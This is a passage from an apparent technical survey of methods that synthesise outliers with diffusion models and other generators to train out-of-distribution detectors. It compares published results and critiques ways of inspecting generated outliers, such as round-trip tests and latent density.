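where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise. To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats this about 50 times. A conditioning vector $c$ steers the result. In Stable Diffusion it comes from the text encoder of CLIP, which converts a prompt such as "a high-quality photo of a jellyfish" into vectors. The network predicts the noise with and without $c$, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

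$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right)$$

If the two predictions at some point are 0.3 and 0.2, then $s = 10$ gives 1.2. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.)

The conditioning vector lies in a continuous space, so a program can supply a vector that matches no real word, and the model will still generate an image.

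### Dream-OOD

Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, use this freedom to make outliers. Their method, Dream-OOD, needs labelled training images, the class names and a finished diffusion model. It has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each image align with the vector for its class name.
2. Sample an outlier vector by adding noise to isolated features, as NPOS does.
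3. Rescale this vector to the length of the class-name vector and put it into the prompt in place of the name.
4. Let Stable Diffusion draw the picture.

The first step is needed because an ordinary classifier's features mean nothing to Stable Diffusion. For an image with features $z$, scaled to length one, and class $y$, the encoder minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(\mathcal{T}(y)^{\top}z/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^{\top}z/\tau\right)},$$

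where $\mathcal{T}(y)$ is the fixed vector for the class name and $\tau = 0.1$. If the products with three class names are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, dividing by $\tau$ gives logits of 8, 5 and 4, and the first class receives a probability of 0.936. Training raises this further, which pulls the images of a class into a compact cluster around its name.

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class and trained a new classifier on them with the energy loss from VOS. The table shows FPR95 (in percent, with ID as the positive class) for ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The $k$-nearest-neighbour score uses no outliers and rejects images whose features lie far from those of the training images.

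| Method | Plants (iNaturalist) | Places | Scenes (SUN) | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 31.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 65.8 | 48.1 | 90.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 28.7 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 12.9 | 41.4 | 91.2 |
| Joint GAN | 83.1 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 67.0 |
| VOS | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| NPOS | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
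| Dream-OOD | 24.1 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 38.8 | 92.0 |

Dream-OOD has the best averages, but ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations and needs no outliers, is only 2.4 points behind on average. Du and colleagues emphasise a gain of 19.8 points on Places over NPOS, which they call the best baseline. In their own results, however, ReAct reaches 45.1% on Places, so the gain over the best baseline there is about 5 points.

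With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Dream-OOD reached an FPR95 of 40.3% and an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 46.7% and 85.9% for NPOS. Training on 300,000 real outlier images instead gave 54.3% and 91.3%, a worse FPR95 but a slightly better AUROC than Dream-OOD.

Du and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing the vector. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Vector in the prompt | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
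|---|---|---|
| Class name plus Gaussian noise | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| Class name plus learned noise | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| Halfway between two class names | 90.8 | 87.1 |
| Names of 900 other ImageNet classes | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0 | 90.2 |

Asking for pictures of other things by name performed worst, and on ImageNet-100 it was worse than the softmax score without outliers. Perhaps ordinary pictures of unrelated objects are too easy to tell from the known classes for the classifier to learn much from them. With the midpoint between two names, Stable Diffusion tends to draw one of the two known objects, so images of known classes end up among the outliers.

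As the noise increases, pictures made from the jellyfish and ladybug classes gradually stop resembling either animal. Du and colleagues got their best results with a variance of 0.03, while 0.2 produced far outliers that did not help. The published variance is hard to reconcile with the pictures. A vector for one word in this version of Stable Diffusion has 768 numbers, so noise with a variance of 0.03 in each has a length of about $\sqrt{0.03 \times 768} \approx 4.8$, much longer than a feature of length one. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation, the noise has a length of about 0.83, which would better explain why the pictures still look like their class.

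Du and colleagues present the ability to inspect outliers directly as the main advance over VOS and NPOS. The jellyfish series supports a modest version of this claim. A person can see when the noise is too weak or too strong, but the images alone don't show what the detector learned from them.

### Embeddings that belong to the generator

Dream-OOD's encoder and Stable Diffusion are separate networks, and only the class-name vectors connect them. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that a vector the encoder considers ordinary may make Stable Diffusion draw something odd, and the reverse. Their method, NCIS, finds the vectors with the diffusion model itself. For each training image $x$ it looks for the conditioning vector $e$ that best helps the model to remove noise from that image:

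$$\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e)\right\rVert^2$$

The search starts at the vector for the class name and stops after three updates, which keeps $e$ close to the name.

NCIS then fits a region to the vectors of each class. A Gaussian is the simple choice, but it can fit poorly if the vectors lie along a curve. For example, if the vectors of one class are spread evenly along the parabola $(u, u^2)$ for $u$ between −1 and 1, a Gaussian fitted to them is centred at (0, 0.33), above the lowest point of the curve, where there are no known vectors.

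The remedy is to straighten the curve first. An invertible network with layers of the form

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; \left(a + t(b, y),\; b\right)$$

learns a separate transformation for each class $y$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two halves of the vector and $t$ is a small network. In the example, subtracting $u^2$ from the second coordinate moves every known vector to $(u, 0)$. The network trains to bring some coordinates close to zero for all known vectors. It can't do this by shrinking everything, because each layer preserves volume. NCIS fits a Gaussian in the straightened space, samples an unlikely point there and applies the inverse. The point (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0.94), just off the curve, and Stable Diffusion draws a picture from it.

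The generated images include a leopard-print boot for the leopard class and a hamster made of green clay. On ImageNet-100, average FPR95 fell to 33.9% and AUROC rose to 93.3%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 10.8%, compared with 40.3% for Dream-OOD, and AUROC was 97.5%.

Doorenbos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the outliers, reasoning that they kept Dream-OOD's training settings. But for CIFAR-100, the NCIS paper lists 250 epochs and the Dream-OOD paper lists 100. The NCIS ablation, which reports mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 using 6,400 outliers, points to another cause.

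| Resizing of outliers | Sampling | Embedding | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Straight class regions | Dream-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Straight class regions | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Curved class regions | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Random choice of the two | Curved class regions | NCIS | 12.8 |

Stable Diffusion generates large images, which must be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels to match CIFAR-100. Keeping the nearest pixel leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing smooths them by averaging neighbouring pixels. The two changes to the resizing accounted for 21.1 points of the 36-point reduction in FPR95, the new embedding for 9.3, and the curved regions for only 1.6. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to what the picture shows. On full-size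 photographs, where resizing matters less, the whole method gained about 5 points.

### Steering the drawing with the classifier

A small change to a conditioning vector can leave the picture almost the same or turn it into something unrecognisable. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, therefore leave the prompt alone and intervene while Stable Diffusion is drawing. Their inputs are an ordinary prompt with the name of a known class and a classifier already trained on the known data. At each step, the program

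1. estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one;
2. gives the estimate to the classifier and computes how unfamiliar it is;
3. changes the noisy picture slightly in the direction that makes the estimate less familiar.

Image-level guidance measures unfamiliarity by the classifier's energy, while feature-level guidance uses the same nearest-neighbour distance as NPOS. Neither requires new training. In effect, the classifier plays the same role as in the joint GAN, but the generator's weights stay fixed and the prompt keeps the image near the class.

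Gao and colleagues use 25 pairs of step sizes to generate 23,000 outliers of varied difficulty. Guided pictures of hens have distorted combs, feathers and claws. The classifier relies most on these parts, so the pictures probably lie near its decision boundary. A person might still call some of them hens, so the outliers may include in-distribution images.

The table gives the diffusion methods' published averages in percent, with ID as the positive class for FPR95. BOOD, a boundary-based method from 2025, perturbs embeddings before decoding them, as Dream-OOD does. Its figures come from Gao and colleagues' comparison.

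| Method | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 | 40.3 | 90.2 |
| BOOD | 35.4 | 92.4 | – | – |
| NCIS | 33.9 | 93.3 | 10.8 | 97.5 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8 | 92.8 | – | – |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.7 | 96.3 | 19.5 | 94.7 |

The 17.7% in the last row looks like a breakthrough, but most of the improvement over NCIS comes from a new detection score. This score mixes the energy $E$ with the nearest-neighbour distance $D$,

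$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,E(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})},$$

where $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of $D$ over the test set and over held-out known images. (A high score here indicates an outlier.) The weight therefore depends on how unusual the test set is as a whole. A deployed classifier that receives one photograph at a time has no such test set, and even a batch would produce a different weight depending on how many outliers it contained.

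With the energy score alone, GOOD has a lower FPR95 than NCIS but also a lower AUROC, so neither is clearly better. GOOD's FPR95 is 32.2% with only image-level guidance and 32.9% with only feature-level guidance. Using both is better by about 1.4 points.

The CIFAR-100 comparison is also uneven. Gao and colleagues compare GOOD with Dream-OOD and another diffusion method, FodFoM, but leave out NCIS, which had already reported a much lower FPR95. Without outliers, their classifier already has an FPR95 of 48.3%, compared with about 80% for the softmax and energy scores in the Dream-OOD study. Much of GOOD's lead over Dream-OOD on this dataset may therefore come from this lower baseline.

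### Keeping the background

All the test sets in these comparisons are far from the known data, which may be why the generated images help. Dream-OOD starts from random noise, so both the object and the background of an outlier change. A detector trained on these outliers can separate them from known images by their backgrounds.

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, a method that replaces the object in a real training image and tries to keep everything else, which the paper calls the nuisance. For example, given a photograph of a barn and the label "airliner", SONA adds noise to the photograph, stopping at a random step between 1 and 50, and then removes the noise while guiding the result towards the new label.

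The guidance has to act in the right places. Write $\psi(c)$ for the difference between the predictions with and without the label $c$, as in the formula for ordinary guidance. Where this difference is large, the label matters to the picture, and where it is close to zero, it hardly does. SONA builds two masks from this, $M_S$ for the object and $M_N$ for the background, and replaces the ordinary guidance with

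$$\underbrace{-M_S(c_{\text{ID}})\odot\psi(c_{\text{ID}})}_{\text{remove the barn}} + \underbrace{M_N(c_{\text{ID}})\odot\psi(c_{\text{ID}})}_{\text{keep the background}} + \underbrace{M_S(c_{\text{OOD}})\odot\left(1-M_N(c_{\text{ID}})\right)\odot\psi(c_{\text{OOD}})}_{\text{add the airliner}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The classifier trains on the result with a flat target. An extra loss term reduces the information that the features of an outlier share with those of its source image, which pushes the classifier to notice what changed.

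Yoon and colleagues tested SONA on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and took the new labels from the other 800 classes. The near test sets contain classes that resemble ImageNet's 1,000 classes but are not among them. The main measure is AUROC, given here as a percentage.

| Outliers in training | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| None, softmax score | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Real photographs of the other 800 classes | 84.8 | 89.0 |
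| VOS | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| NPOS | 79.4 | 94.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 |

Dream-OOD improves far detection but makes near detection worse than using no outliers. The real photographs improve near detection a little, and SONA improves it much more, even though SONA starts from the same 800 class names. This is good evidence that the background matters, because the real photographs show the same kinds of object in their own surroundings.

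The ablation results support this. When the guidance acted on the whole image instead of on separate regions, AUROC on near sets was 82.9%, about the same as the energy score without outliers (82.5%). Removing the old object and adding the new one in the right place gave 84.6%, and adding the term that preserves the background raised this to 88.4%. The extra loss term accounts for 1.2 of these points. On the full ImageNet, SONA reached 85.3% on near sets and 94.8% on far ones, compared with 82.7% and 89.7% for outlier exposure.

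The gains are smaller when the classes are very similar. On a set of North American birds, with some species known and the rest unknown, AUROC for the unknown species rose from 74.6% to 77.5% in one of three splits. For CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the near out-of-distribution set, SONA reaches 84.1%, less than one percentage point above the nearest-neighbour score without outliers.

SONA's design also risks contamination, because one image in ten receives noise for five steps or fewer, too few to change it much. Yoon and colleagues include the removal term partly for this reason. Accuracy on the known classes did not fall (86.6%, compared with 86.4% without outliers), so the few unchanged images, if any, apparently do little harm.

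### Altering training images without a generator

If the background of a training image is so useful, it may be enough to damage the object and put nothing in its place. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, does this with the classifier that is being trained. The method, ASCOOD, computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel,

$$G = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x},$$

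keeps only the largest entries, and adds a large multiple of them to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,G$$

The largest entries tend to lie on the object, so the object breaks up while the background stays intact. A small step in this direction would raise the correct class's logit. Regmi hopes that the classifier is still too confident after the large step, which would make the damaged image a difficult outlier. A simpler variant shuffles the selected pixels. The classifier learns to give a flat prediction for the damaged images. It also rescales every feature vector to a fixed length before the last layer, to limit overconfidence.

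The sign of the gradient step affects detection performance. In a test with known and unknown aircraft models, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 83.6% for subtracting it and 83.9% for shuffling it. With car models, the figures were 91.9%, 86.3% and 85.4%, respectively.

ASCOOD was designed for data in which the background misleads the classifier. In Waterbirds, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a picture of water without a bird can be mistaken for a waterbird. ASCOOD trains on images in which the bird is damaged but the water is intact, which teaches the classifier that water alone does not indicate a waterbird. On pictures of water without birds, it reached an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 77.2% for the softmax score and 91.9% for the best of the 29 other methods. Its FPR95 was 11.4%, compared with 60.4% for the softmax score.

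ASCOOD also does well against diffusion models on ImageNet-100. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent.

| Method | Plants (iNaturalist) | Textures | Mixed photographs (OpenImage-O) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 21.1 / 94.9 | 62.8 / 83.5 | 39.8 / 88.1 | 41.2 / 88.8 |
| Dream-OOD | 14.5 / 96.1 | 60.7 / 84.8 | 32.7 / 90.2 | 36.0 / 90.4 |
| ASCOOD | 18.1 / 95.7 | 25.2 / 94.4 | 26.0 / 92.0 | 23.1 / 94.0 |

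These FPR95 figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Regmi describes a lower value as fewer known images misclassified, which makes OOD the positive class. The softmax results are consistent with this. Their AUROC on plants is nearly the same as the one Du and colleagues report, but their FPR95 is about 11 points lower.

Over nine tenths of ASCOOD's average lead in FPR95 comes from textures, and Dream-OOD is still ahead on plants. On a set of near outliers, the two methods' AUROCs are nearly equal, at 83.9% and 83.3%. Feature rescaling also contributes to the results. On CIFAR-100, replacing Regmi's standardisation with scaling by vector length raised FPR95 from 29.9% to 40.8%. Even so, ASCOOD matches or beats Dream-OOD on most of these tests without drawing anything new.

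Early in training the gradients are unreliable, and Regmi concedes that the altered image may then still be a normal example of its class. A damaged barn helps the classifier learn which features a barn needs, but ASCOOD never shows it a different object, such as an airliner, in the barn's place.

### What the generator has seen and what it cannot draw

Dream-OOD relies on Stable Diffusion, which others trained on LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. This data is left out when Dream-OOD's inputs are described as only the known images and their class names. VOS, NPOS and ASCOOD have no comparable source of outside knowledge. A developer with access to LAION-5B could also search it for real outliers, so the fairer comparison for Dream-OOD is outlier exposure with a well-chosen part of that collection.

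Some of the test images may also be in LAION-5B, since the test sets consist largely of public photographs. Du and colleagues made sure that the test categories did not overlap with the known classes, but did not check whether the generator had trained on the test images. The detector is not trained on LAION-5B itself, so this matters only if the generated outliers resemble the test outliers. They might, since Stable Diffusion could, for example, generate plants like those in the iNaturalist test set when a vector drifts away from the name of an insect. Researchers could screen generated outliers for overlap with the test sets, as Zhang and colleagues did with real outliers, by classifying them or comparing them with the test images.

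SONA usually takes its labels from ImageNet classes that are not in the test sets. In an ablation, Yoon and colleagues instead used prompts from LAION, which could mention anything, including the test categories. Near AUROC fell slightly, from 88.4% to 87.3%, and far AUROC from 95.9% to 94.7%. Prompts that name the test categories therefore don't explain SONA's results, although the pictures could still contain features of those categories.

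Detection suffers when the generator produces the wrong images, as results on textures show. NPOS has an FPR95 of 9.0% on textures, while Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS, which all generate images, have between 45% and 54%. Gao and colleagues explain that textures are easy to separate from the known classes by their features, but that Stable Diffusion does not easily produce images with similar features because of its training data. Their own result of 19.5% is probably due largely to the nearest-neighbour distance in their combined score, since that distance gives 12.9% on textures without any outliers.

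Medical images are a more serious gap. Doorenbos and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion's fixed image decoder limits how realistic their outliers can be in such fields, and suggest using specialised diffusion models. These models need their own training data, so researchers would still have to do some of the data collection that synthetic outliers were meant to avoid.

Image size also affects detection. Gao and colleagues found that a model generating 128 × 128 images worked better for CIFAR-100 than one generating 512 × 512 images, with an FPR95 of 19.5% compared with 25.7%. They suggest that the smaller images lose less information when they are shrunk. The 512 × 512 model was better only on textures, where fine detail presumably helps.

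### Cost compared with sampling vectors

Du and colleagues report the time each method takes on ImageNet-100. VOS takes about 8.2 hours and NPOS 8.4, only slightly longer than training a classifier without outliers. Dream-OOD takes 8.2 hours to train the encoder, 10.1 to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 to train the final classifier. Its total of 26.8 hours is more than three times that of NPOS, and its average FPR95 is 5.2 points lower.

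NCIS requires even more computation. Finding the vectors for the CIFAR-100 training images took about 13 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 104 processor-hours, before any outliers were generated. Doorenbos and colleagues found that using a fraction of the training images gives nearly the same result. SONA saves time by starting from a partly noisy photograph, and it produced 200,000 outliers in 8.1 hours, apparently on eight A40 processors. GOOD needs fewer images than Dream-OOD, but each one requires gradients through the classifier and the diffusion model at every step. ASCOOD generates its outliers during training, which requires an extra gradient computation per batch.

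Generated images have one computational advantage over sampled vectors, which are each tied to one network. An image needs to be generated only once, because it can go into the training data of every later classifier for the same classes. None of these methods needs the diffusion model after training, so a deployed detector runs as fast as one trained on vectors.

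## What can be learned by inspecting a generated outlier

Anyone can look at an outlier image or read an outlier sentence, which is partly why Du and colleagues value Dream-OOD. A person inspecting an outlier may want to know what it is, why the generator produced it, or what the detector learned from it, and these questions need different evidence. If a SONA outlier shows an airliner where a barn used to stand, the picture is enough to identify the sample, and the generator's inputs, a photograph of a barn and the label "airliner", explain why it was produced. It is harder to establish what the detector learned, which may be that a barn needs walls and a roof, or only that generated objects have slightly odd edges. Such superficial cues are a real concern, as the large effect of resizing on NCIS showed.

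### When the picture is the training sample

Sometimes a person sees exactly what the detector trained on, and sometimes only a decoder's rendering of it.

| Method | What the detector trains on | What a person can look at |
|---|---|---|
| OodGAN, OutFlip, prompted LLMs | Sentences | The same sentences |
| POG | Sentences decoded from latent vectors | The same sentences |
| Dream-OOD, SONA | Images, resized to suit the classifier | The images, before or after resizing |
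| Joint GAN | Images from a generator that keeps changing | Images saved during training |
| VOS, NPOS, mixed intent vectors | Feature vectors | A rendering, if someone trains a decoder |

Even an image that is itself the training sample should be viewed at the size the classifier receives. A 512 × 512 image has 256 times as many pixels as the 32 × 32 version that goes into a CIFAR-100 classifier. Shrinking the image may remove a strange texture that was obvious at full size, and it may add jagged edges.

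The joint GAN's generator makes new images for every update, so images from the finished generator may look nothing like those that shaped the classifier early in training. The digits that Lee and colleagues show come from a separate demonstration, in which the generator trained against a fixed classifier already trained to give uncertain predictions on Gaussian noise. These digits illustrate the idea, but the detection results come from other generators, trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers.

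POG's sentences do train the detector, but they don't fully explain why the generator produced them. The auxiliary classifier that steers the generator reads soft tokens, which are blends of words. Suppose it reads a blend of "flashlight" and "radio" and gives each of the two intents 50%. The entropy is 0.69 nats, so the generator gets credit for an ambiguous request. The decoder then prints "turn on the radio", to which the same classifier would give 99%, with an entropy of only 0.06. Anyone who wanted to explain this outlier would need both entropies, and the sentence alone supplies neither. (The falling temperature narrows the gap late in training.)

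SONA leaves a much better record because a program can save each outlier's source photograph, old and new labels, number of noise steps, and the masks that marked the object and the background. In the barn example, the noise stops at step 35. Yoon and colleagues also measured how different the outliers look from their sources using LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features. This distance kept rising with the number of noise steps when the guidance acted on the whole image, but changed little when SONA guided the two regions separately. The record and these measurements help show how the outliers were made, but not which of the remaining differences the detector uses.

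### The round-trip test

A decoder returns something for every vector, including vectors that no real input could produce. The result may look reasonable and still misrepresent the vector. A round trip can expose this. Decode the vector $v$ with the decoder $g$, encode the result with the encoder $h$, and measure how far it lands from the start:

$$d(v) = \lVert h(g(v)) - v \rVert$$

Suppose that the voice assistant's encoder produces two numbers, and that the distance is below 0.5 for 95% of real requests. Two sampled outliers give these results:

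| Sampled vector | Decoded sentence | Encoded again | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 1.0) | turn on the Bluetooth | (2.8, 1.1) | 0.22 |
| (5.0, 4.0) | turn on the flashlight | (2.0, 1.0) | 4.24 |

The Bluetooth sentence is a fair rendering of its vector, but the flashlight sentence isn't, because the encoder places it 4.24 away from its vector. A person who reads only the sentences will report the flashlight outlier as contamination. That report is correct if the detector trains on the sentences, but it may be wrong if the detector trains on the vectors, because the flashlight vector may be far from every real request.

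The distances for real requests are needed as a reference, since a poor decoder makes every distance large. When Marek and colleagues rebuilt POG, for instance, its autoencoder recovered only 0.37% of the words in validation sentences. (Always guessing the most common word should do better than that, so the figure may be a misprint.)

Some vectors fail the test with any decoder. If the classifier's last hidden layer never outputs negative numbers and a sampled vector has a coordinate of −0.8, the features of every possible input are at least 0.8 away from that vector. For other vectors, a large distance could mean either that no input has those features or that one does but the decoder can't find it because it never trained in that region.

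The round trip can also be part of training. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adds a network $Q$ to a GAN to estimate the latent vector behind each generated image, and penalises the squared error of the estimate. This encourages the generator to keep images from different vectors distinguishable. But the penalty is applied to vectors drawn from the ordinary training distribution, so it does less to keep images distinguishable when they come from the unusual vectors that an outlier sampler would pick.

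Doorenbos and colleagues object that the same vector may represent different things in Dream-OOD's image encoder and in Stable Diffusion. One could test this by encoding each generated picture with the image encoder and comparing the direction of the resulting vector with that of the sampled vector. (Their lengths aren't comparable, because Dream-OOD rescales the sampled vector before drawing.) A large angle would mean that the picture isn't the boundary case that the sampler selected. The picture could still be a good outlier, because the final classifier trains on the picture itself.

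A small distance doesn't show that the output is meaningful. An encoder and decoder trained together could encode and decode a nonsense string perfectly. An image encoder may also respond to pixel patterns that people can't see, so an image can have the right embedding while looking like something else.

### Does latent density track meaning?

A GAN can generate nonsense even from latent vectors drawn from the same Gaussian distribution used in training. Krusinga and colleagues drew 50,000 random samples this way from each of two GANs, one trained on MNIST digits and one on CIFAR photographs, and found that the images with the lowest estimated density were badly malformed. Because they looked only at these extreme cases, the result doesn't show how common such failures are. Outlier samplers may be more prone to them, because they deliberately look for unusual vectors.

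One might hope to predict such failures from a density, but the choice of density matters a great deal. The density of a generated image $x = G(z)$ depends on the density of its latent vector and on how much the generator stretches the space around it:

$$P(x) = P(z)\,\left|\det\left(J^{\top}J\right)\right|^{-1/2}$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the generator, which gives the change in every pixel for a small change in each latent coordinate. With a single latent coordinate, the determinant is the squared rate of change. Suppose two latent points both have a density of 0.2. Around the first, the image moves by 0.5 for each unit of latent movement, so the image's density is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Around the second, the image moves by 4, so its density is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Images that change little as the latent point moves therefore receive a high density, regardless of their content.

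Krusinga and colleagues computed the pixel densities of a GAN's generated images and trained a second network to predict the density of any image. Among real digits, the most likely were all 1s, which are similar to one another and mostly black. They remained the most likely even when the GAN had trained on no 1s. Under a GAN trained only on CIFAR, digits were more likely than most CIFAR photographs, and the most likely photographs showed small objects on plain backgrounds. A search for outliers by low pixel density would therefore have chosen ordinary, detailed photographs before digits.

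Ranking images by the density of the latent vector alone, without the stretching factor, matched intuition better. CIFAR photographs now ranked above digits, and the highest-ranked photographs had a large, clear object. The evidence is mostly the researchers' own inspection of the highest- and lowest-ranked images. Their latent version also used the extra network $Q$ in training, so the choice of density wasn't the only change.

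I would not read too much meaning into latent density even so.

The latent vectors here follow a standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on a vector's length, so a vector and its exact opposite have the same density, however different their images are. The photographs with the lowest latent density included a car with its hood open and airplanes against a green sky, which are unusual but valid examples of cars and airplanes. A sampler that selects for low latent density could easily label such images as outliers and contaminate the training data.

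Distance in a classifier's feature space has a similar weakness. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy noise added to the pixels. They flagged a new image if its distance to the nearest training image in feature space was greater than that of 99% of the reference images. NPOS uses the same kind of distance to choose its outliers.

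For one classifier, this rule flagged 90.6% of the simulated images without added noise, yet the classifier identified 93.2% of the flagged images correctly. Another classifier was more accurate on the flagged images (91.7%) than on the others (83.2%). The clean images were unfamiliar because they lacked the noise, but they still showed the same ten targets. The rule also flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, so a large distance does indicate that something about an input is new, though not necessarily its class. Among real radar images, the flagged ones were harder to classify, with the first classifier identifying 77.8% of them correctly, compared with 91.7% of the rest.

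### Reading the published sentences

Sentences are the easiest outliers to judge, and POG and OodGAN each print five examples. A reader has to judge separately whether a sentence is well formed and whether a supported intent could fit it. POG's examples come from OSQ, which has 150 intents, and OodGAN's come from ROSTD, whose assistant supports alarms, reminders and weather.

| Sentence | Generator | Well formed? | Could a supported intent fit? |
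|---|---|---|---|
| Please obtain French | POG | Yes | Unclear, perhaps translation |
| What meetings can I schedule there | POG | Yes | Arguably, scheduling |
| Can you help me an setting | POG | No | Perhaps, changing a setting |
| How can make my phone get | POG | No | No recognisable request |
| I'd like to include the email my my dinner | POG | No | No recognisable request |
| When should I unpack | OodGAN | Yes | No |
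| Give me my Sarasota appointment | OodGAN | Yes | Arguably, showing a reminder |
| Remind me of my 4pm and Game of Thrones alarm | OodGAN | Yes | Arguably, setting a reminder |
| Add day at workout please | OodGAN | No | Unclear, perhaps a reminder |
| Do I need to pack to Galway this umbrella | OodGAN | No | Arguably, a weather question |

Of the five POG sentences in the table, only "When should I unpack" is both well formed and clearly unsupported. Zheng and colleagues describe POG as combining words in a grammatical way, but three of the five sentences are ungrammatical. None is as good an outlier as "turn on the Bluetooth" for a phone without Bluetooth.

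The Game of Thrones sentence suggests how the generator's reward can go wrong. If the intent classifier splits its probability equally between a reminder intent and an alarm intent, the entropy that OodGAN rewards is 0.69 nats, far more than for an ordinary request. The generator could therefore be rewarded for a sentence that fits two supported intents, when the aim was to produce a sentence that fits none. Li and colleagues object to the same confusion in detection scores, but here it would affect the training data. The classifier's actual probabilities for this sentence would show whether that happened.

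Another risk is that the detector learns from the broken sentences to recognise bad grammar. A detector that learned only grammar would accept the fluent real unknown requests in the two datasets, such as "How do you fix a leaking sink" and "Transfer my PayPal balance to my bank". OodGAN's large improvement on ROSTD suggests that its detector learned more than grammar. But the detector might also reject supported requests that a user phrases badly or that speech recognition garbles. Slightly scrambling some known requests and counting how many the detector still accepts would measure this.

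Fluency is a poor guide to how useful an outlier is. The version of POG that also trains on unlabelled requests produced five more of the printed sentences, including "How do you divided for pork" and "When was today's name with delta vehicle". None of the five is grammatical, yet this version had the higher AUROC on every test set. "How do you" and "When was" are typical openings of the factual questions in OSQ's unknown class, and these openings may help the detector more than correct grammar would.

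Five examples are also weak evidence about the rest of the generated outliers. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs at random from a generator that supplied 15,000 training outliers. If one of the five is really a supported request, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such requests runs from 0.5% to 72%. If none is, a share as high as 45% is still plausible, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 sentences with no supported requests among them. Marek and colleagues don't explain how they chose their examples, so the same calculation can't be applied to their generator. They also filter out repeats and near-copies, so their examples don't show how often the generator produced these.

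Choi and colleagues' reading of 200 OutFlip sentences is more informative. They found 14 errors, which corresponds to a contamination rate of roughly 4% to 11%. But the readers had invented the method, and whether a request is supported can be a matter of opinion. A stronger study would use several readers who know the list of intents, and would mix real requests with generated ones without telling the readers which are which. It would also correct for chance agreement. If two readers each call 80% of the sentences unsupported, they will agree on 68% of them even when they judge at random, so an observed agreement of 80% is only 12 percentage points above chance.

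### Nearest neighbours and t-SNE plots

A simple way to interpret an outlier is to list the training examples closest to it in a feature space. For "turn on the Bluetooth", the list would probably start with "turn on the flashlight". The list shows which known request the outlier might be confused with, but not whether the phone has Bluetooth. It also depends on the encoder, so a neighbour that appears with several encoders is more trustworthy.

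A generated sample's nearest neighbour may be the wrong explanation of why the generator produced it. NPOS adds noise to a particular known feature, and the result may be closer to a different known feature. SONA starts from a particular photograph. With such methods, a researcher can test nearest-neighbour search by counting how often it returns the recorded source.

t-SNE draws a whole feature space in two dimensions. For every pair of points it computes how likely point $i$ would be to pick point $j$ as a neighbour,

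$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)},$$

and then arranges the points on the page so that similar probabilities result. The width $\sigma_i$ varies from point to point, to give every point about the same effective number of neighbours.

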